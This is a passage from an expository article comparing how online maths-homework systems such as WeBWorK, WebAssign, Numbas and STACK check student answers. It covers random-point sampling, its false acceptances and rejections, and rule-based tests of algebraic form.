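| WIMS | Configurable number, random | A configurable range | Average difference below a threshold | No count |

The range alone can change the mark. If the key is |x| and a student answers x, WeBWorK accepts the answer one time in 32. The default ranges in mitxgraders and WebAssign contain only positive numbers, so both always accept it. But a positive range helps when x is a length, because the author doesn't have to specify that x is positive. mitxgraders can also draw complex numbers, which distinguishes z² from |z|², even though they are equal for every real z.

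LON-CAPA compares answers algebraically by default, but uses sampling if the author specifies points. For example, `x@1:5#4;10` tests the answer at four random values of x between 1 and 5, and at 10. An author can also write `x@2` to test only at x = 2, but the documentation warns that a student's answer might match at a single point by luck. If the key is 2x² + 4, for example, the wrong answer 6x also gives 12 when x is 2.

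Numbas rejects an answer once the number of failed comparisons reaches the author's limit, so a limit of 1 allows no failures. As in CALM, a higher limit makes it less likely that a right answer is rejected because of one unlucky point, but it also lets more wrong answers pass. Suppose an answer is wrong on a tenth of the range and is tested at ten random points. It passes 35 per cent of the time if all ten must agree, and 74 per cent of the time if one failure is allowed. The equivalent setting in mitxgraders should be used very sparingly, according to its documentation.

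Numbas offers a better remedy, the value generator, which is a short formula that produces the test value for a variable. An author can use it to avoid points where the key is undefined. The formula can also refer to other variables, so the author can test at points where x and y satisfy an equation.

In WIMS, agreement at some points can make up for disagreement at others. With ten points, an answer can pass even when one difference is nearly ten times the threshold, if the other nine are zero.

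### A wrong answer that passes at three fixed points

WebAssign's published default points are 0.123456789012, 0.345678901234 and 0.890123456789. When there are several variables, it tries every combination of these points, so two variables need nine comparisons and three need 27.

Anyone who knows the points can construct a wrong answer that passes. The product of (x − 0.123456789012), (x − 0.345678901234) and (x − 0.890123456789) is a cubic that equals zero at all three, so adding it to the key changes nothing that the software checks. Multiplied out, with its coefficients rounded, the cubic is

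x³ − 1.359x² + 0.46x − 0.038.

If the key is x² + 1, the sum is x³ − 0.359x² + 0.46x + 0.962. At the three test points it differs from the key by less than 0.0001, which is within the tolerance of 0.001, so it counts as correct under WebAssign's rule. But when x is 2, the key equals 5 and this answer equals 8.446. Adding any nonzero multiple of the exact cubic to a key also works, so every key has infinitely many wrong answers that are accepted. No student will type one by accident, but a program that searches for answers that earn the mark might find one. Random points prevent this because nobody knows in advance where the cubic has to vanish.

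WebAssign documents three wrong answers that a student could plausibly type and that pass at the default points:

- For |x + 1|, the answer x + 1 passes because x + 1 is positive at all three points. The suggested remedy is to replace the points with −1.123, 0.345 and 0.890.
- For 1/(x + 100), the answer 1/(x + 110) passes because both values are close to 0.01 and differ by about 0.0009. The author can reduce the tolerance or choose values of x near −100.
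- For (x/2)²⁰, the answer (x/3)²⁰ passes because both are almost zero when x is less than 1. Even at the largest test point, (x/2)²⁰ is only about one ten-millionth.

A relative tolerance removes the second problem, since 1/(x + 110) is about 9 per cent smaller than 1/(x + 100). It nearly removes the third, since WeBWorK would accept (x/3)²⁰ only if all five points fell within about 0.5 of zero, where its special rule applies. That happens roughly one time in a thousand.

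### A right answer that passes about a third of the time

On the WeBWorK forum, Bentley Garrett asked about a problem whose key was

1/(cos x · (1 − 3 tan x)^(1/3)).

Garrett entered an equivalent answer, 1/((cos x)³ − 3 sin x (cos x)²)^(1/3), with cos x moved inside the cube root as (cos x)³. WeBWorK marked this same answer right on some submissions and wrong on others.

Every real number has a real cube root. For example, the cube root of −8 is −2. But a computer usually calculates a power such as u^(1/3) as exp(⅓ ln u), and a negative number has no real logarithm. In a second thread, Bentley Garrett reported that WeBWorK could not evaluate (1 − 3 tan x)^(1/3) where the base was negative, and attributed the failure to this method of calculation.

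If that is how WeBWorK calculates cube roots, its rule for choosing points leads to the following figures:

- The key has a computed value only where tan x is less than 1/3. Between −2 and 2, this is true from −π/2 to about 0.322 and from π/2 to 2, a total length of 2.322. WeBWorK discards all other points.
- The student's form needs (cos x)³(1 − 3 tan x) to be positive. On the first stretch cos x is positive, and the two forms agree. On the second, from π/2 to 2, cos x is negative, so the student's form has no computed value.
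- The second stretch has a length of 0.429, or about 18 per cent of the usable range. A single point therefore avoids it with a probability of 0.815, and all five points avoid it with a probability of 0.815⁵, or about 36 per cent.

So the right answer fails nearly two times in three. By default, the student then gets a message that the answer has a different domain from the key, although the two domains are identical with ordinary cube roots. Switching on `checkUndefinedPoints` would lower the pass rate to about 30 per cent, because the two forms also disagree between −2 and −π/2, where only the student's form has a computed value.

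A reply in the first thread advised choosing an interval where the inputs to the cube roots are positive. Garrett summed this up as choosing a range inside the domain of the function, which is not quite enough. Everywhere between 1.6 and 2, the key is defined but the student's form is not, so the right answer would always fail. The interval from −1.5 to 0.3 works because both cube roots have positive inputs there, but to choose it the author has to foresee how students might rearrange the answer.

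Allowing complex numbers doesn't solve the problem either. mitxgraders can take roots of negative numbers, and according to its documentation, this lets authors keep the default range in most cases. But the usual complex cube root of −8 is 1 + √3 i, not −2. If the library follows that convention, Garrett's two forms have different values wherever cos x is negative, which is most of the default range from 1 to 5. The student would get no error message and would pass about once in 2,200 attempts.

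Sources on WeBWorK conflict on whether the test points change when a student resubmits. Garrett's marks changed from one submission to the next. WeBWorK's *Setting the Domain for Answer Checking* states that reloading the page changes the points, and recommends reloading several times to see whether a checker is reliable. But in another forum thread, Jordan explains that the points depend on the seed, a number WeBWorK stores for each student and problem so that the student gets the same version of the problem every time. The accounts may describe different versions of the software. If the points change, a student with a 36 per cent chance of passing on each attempt has a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. If the points stay the same, a correct answer that is marked wrong once will be marked wrong whenever the student resubmits it.

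### When WeBWorK can't find enough points

Garrett's first thread described a second problem, with the answer key 2/(t²√(8eᵗ − 8e + 1)). WeBWorK sometimes marked an equivalent answer right, but on other submissions it reported that it could not generate enough valid points for comparison.

The square root requires 8eᵗ to be greater than 8e − 1, so t must be greater than about 0.953, which is true for only 26 per cent of the default range. WeBWorK would need about 19 draws on average to find five usable points, and it stops if it has found too few. The student then gets the message, although which points are usable depends only on the key and not on the student's answer.

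Spencer, in *Error*, got the same message on some seeds of a problem about simplifying square roots with two variables. Jordan attributed this to some seeds producing too many negative values. Spencer had already set the range to between 100 and 101 for the two parts of the key, but the message still appeared, probably because his code also multiplied the key by the student's answer before comparing, and the resulting formula didn't inherit the range. Setting a range of 2 to 5 for each variable separately solved the problem.

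The failure can also occur when the key is defined on half the default range. In *One random seed can't generate enough comparison points*, Shulman reported a problem from WeBWorK's shared library whose formula is defined for all positive x. The problem generally worked but always failed with seed 1157. Shulman asked how to see which points the software was trying, and someone replied that a diagnostic option lists them, but only when the software has found enough points.

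Authors can prevent the error by choosing the points themselves. For example, √(x² − 4) has a value only at the two ends of the default range, so WeBWorK's *Formula Test Points* supplies −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 instead. Each point needs a value for every variable in the context, in alphabetical order, even if the formula doesn't use them all. Garrett's formula x√(1 + 24x) failed at 2, 3, 4 and 5, where it is defined, because the problem also declared a variable y and the points gave no value for it.

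Points near a vertical asymptote or a zero of the key are also risky, because rounding errors there become large compared with the value. Paul Pearson, who answered Garrett's second question, picks a range where the function's absolute value stays between 0.0001 and 1,000.

### When the variables depend on each other

The procedure so far draws each variable independently, which is wrong for implicit differentiation. Suppose a question asks for dy/dx on the circle x² + y² = 1. The usual answer is −x/y, but xy/(x² − 1) is also correct because x² − 1 = −y² on the circle. At the point (0.6, 0.8), both equal −0.75. At (0.5, 0.5), which isn't on the circle, the first is −1 and the second is −1/3, so a test that draws x and y independently will reject the second form.

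In *WeBWorK debugging*, a thread that Fitzpatrick (2025) started, Jordan describes meeting this problem when he wrote implicit differentiation questions for WeBWorK. Students were losing marks for good answers. Jordan considers the second derivative a more likely source of trouble than his first example. Students often reach (−y² − x²)/y³, and an observant student will simplify it to −1/y³, which is equal to the first expression only on the circle.

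His solution was to sample points on the curve. For the circle, the code can draw a random t and use (cos t, sin t). Most curves have no such formula, so the code draws a random x and solves for y.

This repair caused the error Fitzpatrick asked about. The curve in his problem was (3x² + 2y³)⁴ = 2, whose derivative is −x/y². One student in a class of about 200 reported that WeBWorK could not evaluate the formula at the point (−0.629604933007655, 0), where the derivative is undefined because y is zero. Fitzpatrick entered the same answer and got no error.

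The odd-looking number is the left end of the range from which the code draws x, and the curve crosses the x-axis exactly there. The possible values of x go up from that end in steps of 0.01. There are 126 of them, so the chance that at least one of five points lands on the crossing is about 4 per cent.

Another participant suggested deleting the special points and letting WeBWorK choose the points itself. That would remove the division by zero but bring back the false rejections that Jordan had written the code to prevent. Jordan proposed redrawing the points whenever a y-value is zero. He also found a misplaced plus-or-minus sign in the same code that could produce even roots of negative numbers in other versions of the problem.

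Answers that are equations need another way of sampling. Two equations are equivalent if they are true at the same points. If the key is x² + y² = 1, random points almost never lie on the curve, so the key is false at nearly all of them. An equation that is never true, such as x² + y² = −1, would then agree with the key at nearly all of them. Testing only points on the curve would instead accept an equation that is always true, such as x = x.

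Numbas therefore tells authors to test both solutions and non-solutions. For the circle, its documentation gives this generator for y:

```
random(sqrt(1-x^2), random(vRange))
```

About half the time the generator produces a y that lies on the circle, and otherwise it produces a random value. With ten points, the chance that they are all of the same kind is about 0.2 per cent. However, the generator uses only the positive square root, so the solutions it produces all lie on the upper half of the circle. A student who answers y = √(1 − x²), which describes only that half, therefore agrees with the key at every point tested. The author can fix this by adding the negative root to the list.

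WeBWorK searches for solutions at random. According to WeBWorK's *Implicit Equations Evaluators*, this search can fail, causing right answers to be marked wrong or wrong answers to be marked right. Lorton, in *Implicit Equation*, asked students for level curves of the form x² − y² = c. The checker worked for smaller values of c, but when c was 4 it reported that it couldn't find any solutions. By default, x and y both range from −2 to 2, so the only solutions were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which a random search has almost no chance of hitting. Widening the range solved the problem.

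Lorton had already supplied those two points as solutions and expected WeBWorK to test nothing else. Jordan pointed out that a student could then answer y = 0, which is also true at both points. As he read the code, the checker tries the author's solutions in the student's equation, then looks for solutions of the student's equation and tries them in the key. The author's points are still useful when a student gives only part of the curve. For example, x = √(y² + 4) describes only the right-hand branch, and all its solutions satisfy the key, so the checker catches the mistake by trying the author's point (−2, 0) in the student's equation.

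### Sampling compared with simplification

Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2010), in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, call WeBWorK's random evaluation "unreasonably effective" for a wide range of calculus and pre-calculus problems. The praise is notable because Sangwin designed STACK, which relies on computer algebra. They give no error rates to support this judgement, and they also consider the methods of Maple T.A. and STACK good within their scope.

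Evaluating both sides at a few suitable points is enough to accept Cardano's expression, the cotangent identity and the combined logarithms from the previous section, all of which `AlgEquiv` rejects. The software doesn't need any built-in identities, and the calculation doesn't become unmanageably large when the author combines several functions.

High powers are an exception. Most values of (x − a)^6000, which `AlgEquiv` could handle, are useless for comparison. If x and a differ by more than about 1.13, the result is too large for a computer's standard decimal format, and if they differ by less than about 0.99, it is so small that WeBWorK treats it as zero. Only about 5 per cent of the default range lies between these limits, so the test could hardly distinguish the 6000th power from the 5000th.

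Sampling also requires question authors to anticipate different things. Instead of knowing which simplifying functions an answer might need, as they must with computer algebra, they have to know where the key, and any form a student might give it, can be calculated. Most teachers probably find this easier, since domains are part of the mathematics they teach and `radcan` isn't. But in the cases of Garrett and Fitzpatrick, people who knew the mathematics well were still caught out by details of the calculation. Their students also complained that the same answer could be marked right for one person and wrong for another, which seldom happens with computer algebra.

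In theory, the weakness of sampling is false acceptance, because agreement at five points can't prove that two functions are equal. The forum disputes are mostly about false rejections and error messages, as one would expect, since false acceptances are less likely to draw complaints. Bradford and colleagues write that few things damage teaching more than a wrong answer marked right, and that a class can easily lose confidence after the teacher has had to overrule the computer a few times.

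Two answers are equal if algebra reduces their difference to zero by valid steps. They are not equal if their values at some point differ by far more than rounding could explain, provided both expressions are calculated under the same conventions. If software ran both tests, the only doubtful answers would be those for which it found neither a proof of equality nor such a difference. STACK's advice to put a numerical test after a failed `AlgEquiv` partly follows this approach, but accepts the doubtful answers.

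## Stricter senses of equality

Simplification and sampling both check whether two answers have the same value. Suppose a question asks students to expand (x + 1)², and the key is x² + 2x + 1. One student writes x² + x + x + 1 and another writes 2x + x² + 1. Both answers equal the key for every x, so both methods accept them. A teacher would probably accept the second without comment but ask the first student to add x and x.

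### Mathematically right, pedagogically wrong

The example comes from a 2009 paper by Bradford and colleagues, the forerunner of their 2010 article. They point out that the student has an explicit task, to expand the bracket, and an implicit one, to tidy up the result. The reply x² + x + x + 1 is mathematically correct, because it has the right value, but not pedagogically correct, because the student hasn't finished the work. The reply 2x + x² + 1 is correct in both ways. Its only fault is aesthetic, since most people write the highest power first, and Bradford and colleagues leave aesthetics aside as too subjective.

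Adding the word "simplify" to the question doesn't help much. The paper cites a 1904 algebra textbook in which the word usually means removing brackets and collecting like terms. But one exercise in the same book is to simplify (a⁴ + a²b² + b⁴)/(a³ − b³), which requires factoring the numerator and denominator and cancelling to get (a² − ab + b²)/(a − b). French mathematics teachers at a summer school Davenport taught eventually admitted that by "simplify" they meant "give me what I expect".

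Bradford and colleagues therefore ask under which congruence the pupil's answer equals the teacher's, rather than whether it is right. A congruence is an equivalence relation that also holds inside larger expressions. If a and b count as equal, then so do a + c and b + c, and so do sin a and sin b. Any set of algebraic rules generates a congruence. If the teacher's answer is x² + 2x + 1 and the rules allow only reordering and regrouping, then 2x + x² + 1 equals it but x² + x + x + 1 doesn't. Adding a rule for collecting like terms makes both expressions equal to the teacher's answer.

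The paper describes four senses of equality, from the strictest to the loosest:

- The two expressions are identical, down to the order of their terms. Only x² + 2x + 1 equals the key.
- They differ at most in the order and grouping of terms and factors. Now 2x + x² + 1 equals the key too. But x + x still differs from 2x, because getting from one to the other means carrying out an addition, and 2(x + 1) differs from 2x + 2, because the student hasn't carried out the multiplication.
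- They always have the same value, which the paper calls extensional equivalence. Both students' replies equal the key.
- They have the same value after a change of variable names. Even t² + 2t + 1 equals the key.

Software can only approximate equality of value. In one of the paper's examples, a reply to the expansion question gives the coefficient of x as the largest n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. That number is 2, so the reply is correct, but proving it requires Fermat's Last Theorem. The paper's remedy is to forbid such notation at this level.

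Allowing other variable names matters when students choose their own letters. In another of the paper's questions, students write an equation for a rectangle that is 8 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 33 cm². Telling them to call the width x would make marking easier, but it would also make a decision for them that the question is meant to test. Renaming variables doesn't cover every good answer, though. The paper expects both x(x + 8) = 33 and l(l − 8) = 33, where l is the length. Replacing x with l in the first equation gives l(l + 8) = 33, which has different solutions from the second, so the question's author would need two answer keys.

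### Underlying, venial and fatal rules

Most marking decisions fall somewhere between "the same apart from order" and "the same value". To describe this middle ground, Bradford and colleagues treat a computer algebra system as a list of rules for rewriting expressions, whether or not it works that way internally. For each question, the teacher sorts the rules into three classes:

| Class | What it contains | Example in a differentiation question | Mark if the answer needs such a rule to match the key |
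|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying | Rules that make no difference to the answer's quality | a · b = b · a | 1 |
| Venial | Rules the student ought to have applied | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.8 |
| Fatal | Rules the question is about | The derivative of sin x is cos x | 0 |

The software searches for the smallest set of rules that connects the student's answer with the key. If underlying rules are enough, the mark is 1. If venial rules are also needed, the mark is 0.8. For the expansion question, reordering is underlying, collecting like terms is venial, and multiplying out brackets is fatal, so 2x + x² + 1 gets 1 and x² + x + x + 1 gets 0.8.

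If the software needs a fatal rule to connect an answer with the key, the answer has the right value but leaves the main task undone. For example, a student who has to differentiate xeˣ may apply the product rule but leave the derivatives of x and eˣ unevaluated. This answer scores 0, but the student can get feedback that it is unfinished, not false. If all the rules together don't connect an answer with the key, the software treats it as mathematically wrong.

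The paper applies this to answers to "differentiate sin²(2x)". The first column of marks shows what a human marker might give, and the other two come from the rules. The human marks are illustrations, described in the paper as somewhat arbitrary, and not data from a marking study. The complete figures are in the slides Bradford and colleagues presented in June 2009.

| Student's answer | Human mark | Rules without trigonometry | With sin a cos a = ½ sin 2a as an underlying rule |
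|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sin 2x cos 2x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 sin 2x cos 2x + 2 sin 2x cos 2x | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 sin 4x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 sin 2x cos 2x | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| x/4 − sin(4x)/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules match the human marker's judgement on the two untidy answers. One still needs its integers multiplied and the other needs its like terms collected, and leaving either step undone is a forgivable fault. An ordinary equivalence test would have given both answers full marks.

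The answer 2 sin 4x is correct and the shortest in the table, but it scores 0 at first, only because the system has no rule connecting it with 4 sin 2x cos 2x. If the teacher adds that rule as an underlying rule, both forms get full marks; if the teacher adds it as a venial rule, 2 sin 4x becomes the expected answer and 4 sin 2x cos 2x drops to 0.8. The slides suggest that a teacher could change the rule's class during a course, first accepting either form, then deducting a tenth of the mark, and after a couple of weeks deducting a fifth.

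The rules can't reproduce the 0.7 for 2 sin 2x cos 2x. This student forgot a factor of 2 from the chain rule, and no valid rule will turn a wrong answer into the key. To give partial credit, the software could use a "buggy rule", a common mistake written as a rule, such as (x + y)ⁿ = xⁿ + yⁿ. It could also check whether the answer is a constant multiple of the key.

According to the paper, the student in the last row integrated by mistake. But the integral of sin²(2x) is x/2 − sin(4x)/8, so the printed answer is also wrong as an integral. A test designed to tell the student about the mix-up by comparing the answer with the correct integral would not find a match.

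The same answer can deserve different marks in different lessons. In *Formal Statements of Pedagogic Correctness*, an outline for a PhD project, Davenport (2014) considers the answer y + x + y when the key is x + 2y. It is wrong if the lesson is about collecting terms, worth 8 out of 10 if the class has already covered that, and right if collecting terms is irrelevant to the question. The rule for collecting terms would be fatal in the first case, venial in the second and underlying in the third.

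Sometimes even the order of terms matters. Bradford and colleagues note that a teacher would accept a power series written as 1 − x + x² − x³ + … but not one with its terms shuffled. In linear algebra, M⁻¹v could be a partly correct solution to a system of equations or no solution at all, depending on whether the teacher wanted the inverse worked out.

### STACK's equality tests, from strict to loose

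Sangwin is a co-author of both papers and the designer of STACK, whose documentation uses the same (x + 1)² example to explain why one equality test isn't enough. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists the tests in approximate order of strictness. Under the documented rules, five of them would treat these replies to the expansion question as follows:

| Test | `2*x+x^2+1` | `1*x^2+2*x+1` | `x^2+x+x+1` | `t^2+2*t+1` |
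|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CasEqual` | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `EqualComAss` | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `EqualComAssRules`, with a rule that removes a factor of 1 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| `AlgEquiv` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| `SubstEquiv` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

STACK's `CasEqual` switches simplification off and checks whether the two parse trees are identical. In the trial results, it rejects x + x² for x² + x, and 2² for 4. It even rejects +1 − 2 for 1 − 2, because the extra plus sign adds an operation to the tree. The documentation recommends testing for a definite mathematical property instead where possible, since the result of `CasEqual` depends on how Maxima stores an expression.

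`SubstEquiv` is looser than `AlgEquiv`, the standard equivalence test. It tries every way of matching the student's variables with the teacher's and runs `AlgEquiv` on each. STACK limits the test to four variables, which can be matched in 24 ways, while five can be matched in 120. The test is useful for differential equations, where one student may call the arbitrary constants A and B and another P and Q.

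STACK's *SubstEquiv* can also accept wrong answers. In its trial results, the answer {x = 1, y = 2} passes against the key {x = 2, y = 1} because exchanging x and y turns one into the other. A student who solved two simultaneous equations and mixed up the values would get full marks. To prevent this, the question author can give the test a list of variables that must keep their names. With x on the list, A cos x + B sin x still matches P cos x + Q sin x, but A cos t + B sin t no longer does. The feedback also needs attention because, when the names differ, the student reads that the answer "would be correct" with other variables, even though the test has accepted it.

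### How EqualComAss keeps sums undone

If Maxima simplified the student's answer before the comparison, x + x would become 2x, and the test could not detect that the student had left the answer unsimplified. In their slides, Bradford and colleagues conclude that no algebra system may process the student's input before the marking software does.

`EqualComAss` is short for "equal up to commutativity and associativity", the laws for reordering and regrouping sums and products. As STACK's *Rule-based answer tests* explains, the test switches simplification off and treats operations as nouns, which represent operations without performing them. STACK replaces the plus sign with its own operator, `nounadd`, and the multiplication sign with `nounmul`. Maxima has no instructions for calculating with these operators, so 1 `nounadd` 1 stays as it is and doesn't match 2. The test then puts terms and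 factors into a standard order and compares the two expression trees.

Minus and division need extra care because their order matters: a − b isn't b − a. STACK turns a minus sign into a factor called `UNARY_MINUS`, and it turns division by b into multiplication by `UNARY_RECIP(b)`, the reciprocal of b. Only sums and products remain, and their parts can change places. Four expressions show the effect, with a dot for `nounmul`:

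```
x*(-y)    becomes    UNARY_MINUS · x · y
-(x*y)    becomes    UNARY_MINUS · x · y
x/(-y)    becomes    x · UNARY_RECIP(UNARY_MINUS · y)
-(x/y)    becomes    UNARY_MINUS · x · UNARY_RECIP(y)
```

The two products match. The two quotients are equal but don't match, because the minus sign in x/(−y) is inside the reciprocal and reordering can't bring it out. The test also doesn't cancel two minus signs, so (−x)(−x) doesn't match x · x.

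Some of these rejections would annoy teachers. In STACK's published trial results, `EqualComAss` rejects ½(a + b) when the expected answer is (a + b)/2, because the first expression contains a factor of 1, from the top of the fraction ½, and the second doesn't. It also rejects √3 for 3^(1/2), and 4.0 for 4. The note for the teacher's statistics records whether `AlgEquiv` would have accepted the answer, so a teacher can separate answers in the wrong form from answers with the wrong value.

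### Adding rules one at a time

`EqualComAssRules` starts from the same noun form and lets the author add rules by name. The rule `oneMul` replaces 1 · x with x, which is enough to make ½(a + b) match (a + b)/2. `negDiv` moves a minus sign out of a denominator, and `negNeg` cancels two minus signs. Together, these two rules make (−x)/(−y) match x/y.

STACK's documentation applies the test to a prime factorisation question, in which students have to factor 1617 and the key is 3¹ · 7² · 11¹. `AlgEquiv` alone is not enough, because it would accept 1617 itself. The question's author wants to accept 3 · 7² · 11 and, more generously, 2⁰ · 3¹ · 5⁰ · 7² · 11¹, which lists every prime up to 11 and gives 2 and 5 the power 0. To mark the second answer, the example gives the test the student's expression, the key and the list of rules `[oneMul,idPow,zPow]`.

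The test applies the rules in turn to both expressions and repeats this until neither changes. Taken in the order listed, they have the following effect:

| Rule applied | Student's answer | Key |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2⁰ · 3¹ · 5⁰ · 7² · 11¹ | 3¹ · 7² · 11¹ |
| `oneMul` (1 · x → x) | No change | No change |
| `idPow` (x¹ → x) | 2⁰ · 3 · 5⁰ · 7² · 11 | 3 · 7² · 11 |
| `zPow` (x⁰ → 1, if x ≠ 0) | 1 · 3 · 1 · 7² · 11 | No change |
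| `oneMul` again | 3 · 7² · 11 | 3 · 7² · 11 |

The trees now match, so the answer passes. The first use of `oneMul` does nothing because the factors of 1 don't appear until `zPow` has run, so the test has to repeat the list. This answer would pass without `idPow`, since both sides contain 3¹ and 11¹, but the author needs `idPow` for students who write plain 3 and 11.

With the same three rules, the test rejects 3 · 7 · 7 · 11, which is also a correct prime factorisation, because none of them turns 7 · 7 into 7². Adding `intFac`, a rule that factors integers, would be a mistake because it would factor 1617 for the student, and the test would then accept the unfactored number. In the terms of the 2009 paper, `intFac` is the fatal rule for this question, and the question's author has classed `oneMul`, `idPow` and `zPow` as underlying.

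The primes can come in any order. An older edition of STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* documentation told authors that they couldn't enforce an order. The current edition lists a `noncomMul` option that switches off the reordering of factors, but its prime-factorisation example still repeats the old warning.

### Why the rules run in one direction

A test that repeats its rules until nothing changes must be certain to stop. The essential condition, which STACK's developers state, is that no combination of rules may loop. `intFac` factors integers and `intMul` multiplies them, so together they could turn 6 into 2 · 3 and back indefinitely. STACK returns an error if the two are used together. Its documentation also argues that the process must stop because every rule shortens the expression, which cannot continue forever. This holds for `oneMul`, `idPow` and `zPow`, but not for `intFac`,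 which turns 18 into the longer 2 · 3². `intFac` still stops because primes have no smaller factors.

For the same reason, the list has no general rule for expanding brackets. Replacing a(b + c) with ab + ac makes the expression longer, and a rule that takes out common factors would undo it. Two of STACK's existing rules conflict in this way. To match −(x − y) with y − x, `negOrd` takes a minus sign out of a bracket whose leading term is negative, while `negDist` multiplies a minus sign into a bracket. An author can use either rule, but not both.

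The developers also left out the laws of indices, because these easily lead to mathematical errors. The 2009 paper's rules would also cause a loop. To expand (x + 1)², the paper uses the rule Zⁿ = Z · Zⁿ⁻¹, and its venial rules include collecting Zᵐ · Zⁿ into Zᵐ⁺ⁿ. A program that tested equality by applying both rules from left to right would turn x² into x · x and back into x² without ever finishing. The loop doesn't affect the paper's argument, which only has to define when two expressions are equal.

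Simplification rules can terminate and still give a wrong result. The rule `zeroPow` replaces 0ˣ with 0 unless x is 0, because 0⁰ is undefined. But the test doesn't do arithmetic unless the author asks for it, so it doesn't evaluate the exponent in 0^(1−1), and the rule replaces this undefined expression with 0. STACK's documentation uses this example to warn authors that simplification isn't guaranteed to be mathematically correct.

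In the published trial, however, STACK doesn't accept the answer 0^(1−1) when the key is 0, even with `zeroPow` switched on. It reports an error in the student's answer, probably because it also evaluates the answer normally and gets 0⁰. The error prevents the answer from being wrongly accepted in this case, but the rule is still unsafe.

### What STACK has built from the 2009 proposal

In December 2014, Davenport wrote that nobody had yet implemented or tested the scheme of rule classes. STACK's developers introduced `EqualComAssRules` in April 2021 and released it that July in version 4.3.9. Their immediate reason was that authors needed STACK to evaluate some operations in an answer and leave others alone. But the result is close to the paper's central idea, since an author can now choose the rules under which two answers count as equal.

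The three classes, each with its own mark, are not a built-in feature, but an author can imitate them by running several tests, strictest first. For the derivative of sin²(2x), `EqualComAss` would accept 4 sin 2x cos 2x for full marks, and `EqualComAssRules` with `intMul` would then accept 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x for a mark of 0.8.

The imitation fails for 2 sin 2x cos 2x + 2 sin 2x cos 2x, because STACK's list has no rule for collecting like terms. `intAdd` adds integers, so it turns (3 + 2)x + x into 5x + x but not into 6x. The list also has no rule for sin a cos a, so the author would have to enter 2 sin 4x as a second key. STACK doesn't support user-defined rules, so authors can't add the missing ones. It also lacks the interface that Bradford and colleagues wanted in 2010, in which a teacher would assign each rule or group of rules to a class.

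The missing rule for like terms also affects the expansion question. `EqualComAss` rejects both x² + x + x + 1 and the unexpanded (x + 1)², and in each case it records that `AlgEquiv` would accept the answer. To give 0.8 for the first answer and nothing for the second, the author has to add a test for expanded form.

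## Checking the algebraic form of an answer

When a question asks students to expand (x + 1)², a test that checks only value gives full marks to a student who types the expression back unchanged. The same happens when a question asks students to factor an expression, simplify it or split it into partial fractions.

Students can also return the question as the answer in calculus. Asked to differentiate sin²(2x), a student can enter `diff(sin(2*x)^2,x)`, because `AlgEquiv` in STACK carries out the `diff` command. A list of forbidden words can block that command, but it can't stop a student who is asked to factor x² − 1 from entering x² − 1, because a correct answer might need the same notation.

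A factoring question therefore needs a test of form, and the simplest one is too weak. Bradford and colleagues point out that if the software only looks for a multiplication at the top of the parse tree, a student can "factor" x² − 1 as 1 × (x² − 1). They propose three separate checks: whether the answer has the requested form, whether its value is right, and whether the student has finished the work. Their example is to express (x − 3)/((x − 2)(x² − 1)) in partial fractions. The full answer is 1/(x − 1) − 2/(3(x + 1)) − 1/(3(x − 2)), and each of the following answers fails a different check:

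| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| (x + 5)/(3(x² − 1)) − 1/(3(x − 2)) | Form: the first fraction can still be split |
| 2/(x − 1) − 4/(3(x + 1)) − 2/(3(x − 2)) | Value: every term is twice what it should be |
| A sum with terms such as (2 − 3)/((x − 2)(2² − 1)) | Unfinished: the student has put numbers into a formula and left the arithmetic undone |

### STACK's form tests

STACK's *Algebraic Form* describes six tests for named forms. Four of them also compare the value with the key, and two don't.

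| Test | Form it looks for | Checks the value? |
|---|---|---|
| `FacForm` | A polynomial factored over the rational numbers | Yes |
| `PartFrac` | Partial fractions | Yes |
| `SingleFrac` | One fraction | Yes |
| `CompSquare` | A completed square, a(…)² + b | Yes |
| `LowestTerms` | Numerical fractions in lowest terms, with no roots or complex numbers in a denominator | No |
| `Expanded` | All brackets multiplied out | No |

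`FacForm` requires a product of irreducible factors, meaning factors that can't be factored further. Students can write the factors, and the terms inside them, in any order, because the test doesn't compare the answer with the output of Maxima's `factor` command. In STACK's trial results for `FacForm`, the test rejects x(2x − 6), with feedback to take a common factor out of 2x − 6. It also rejects x(x − 4 + 4/x) for x² − 4x + 4, because the bracket isn't a polynomial. By the same rules, 1 × (x² − 1) should fail, since x² − 1 can still be factored.

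`FacForm` is more lenient than its description suggests. It accepts x² − 2, which cannot be factored over the rational numbers, but it also accepts (x − √2)(x + √2). It accepts 24(x − 1/4) for 24x − 6, where most teachers would expect 6(4x − 1). It is no use for whole numbers, since 6 counts as already factored in the trial results. According to the documentation, question authors should use `EqualComAss` for those.

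STACK's `PartFrac` test would probably catch the first answer in Bradford and colleagues' example. It rejects 1/(n(n + 1)) + 1/n because the first fraction can still be split. More surprisingly, it rejects n/(2n − 1) − (n + 1)/(2n + 1) when the model answer is 1/(4n − 2) − 1/(4n + 2), although the two are equal and both have simple linear denominators. `PartFrac` requires each numerator to have a lower degree than its denominator, and the rejected fractions don't meet this condition. The first equals ½ + 1/(4n − 2) and the second equals ½ + 1/(4n + 2), so the halves cancel in the subtraction.

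Bradford and colleagues ask how a teacher would judge the same expression with the signs reversed. It passes if the numerator and denominator may have the same degree, and it fails if the numerator's degree must be lower. STACK has already chosen one of these definitions, so the question's author has to know which one the class has learned. `PartFrac` accepts 3(1/(x + 1) + 1/(x + 2)), although this is a product and not a sum of fractions. It also accepts 1/(n + 1) + 1/(1 − n) for 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n − 1), a change of sign that teachers rarely care about.

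If a student leaves out a term, the feedback from `PartFrac` gives the denominator the answer would have as a single fraction and the one it should have. STACK also has a function that helps authors explain the next step. It rewrites the numerator of (9y − 8)/(y − 4)² as 9(y − 4) + 28, from which the student can read off 9/(y − 4) + 28/(y − 4)².

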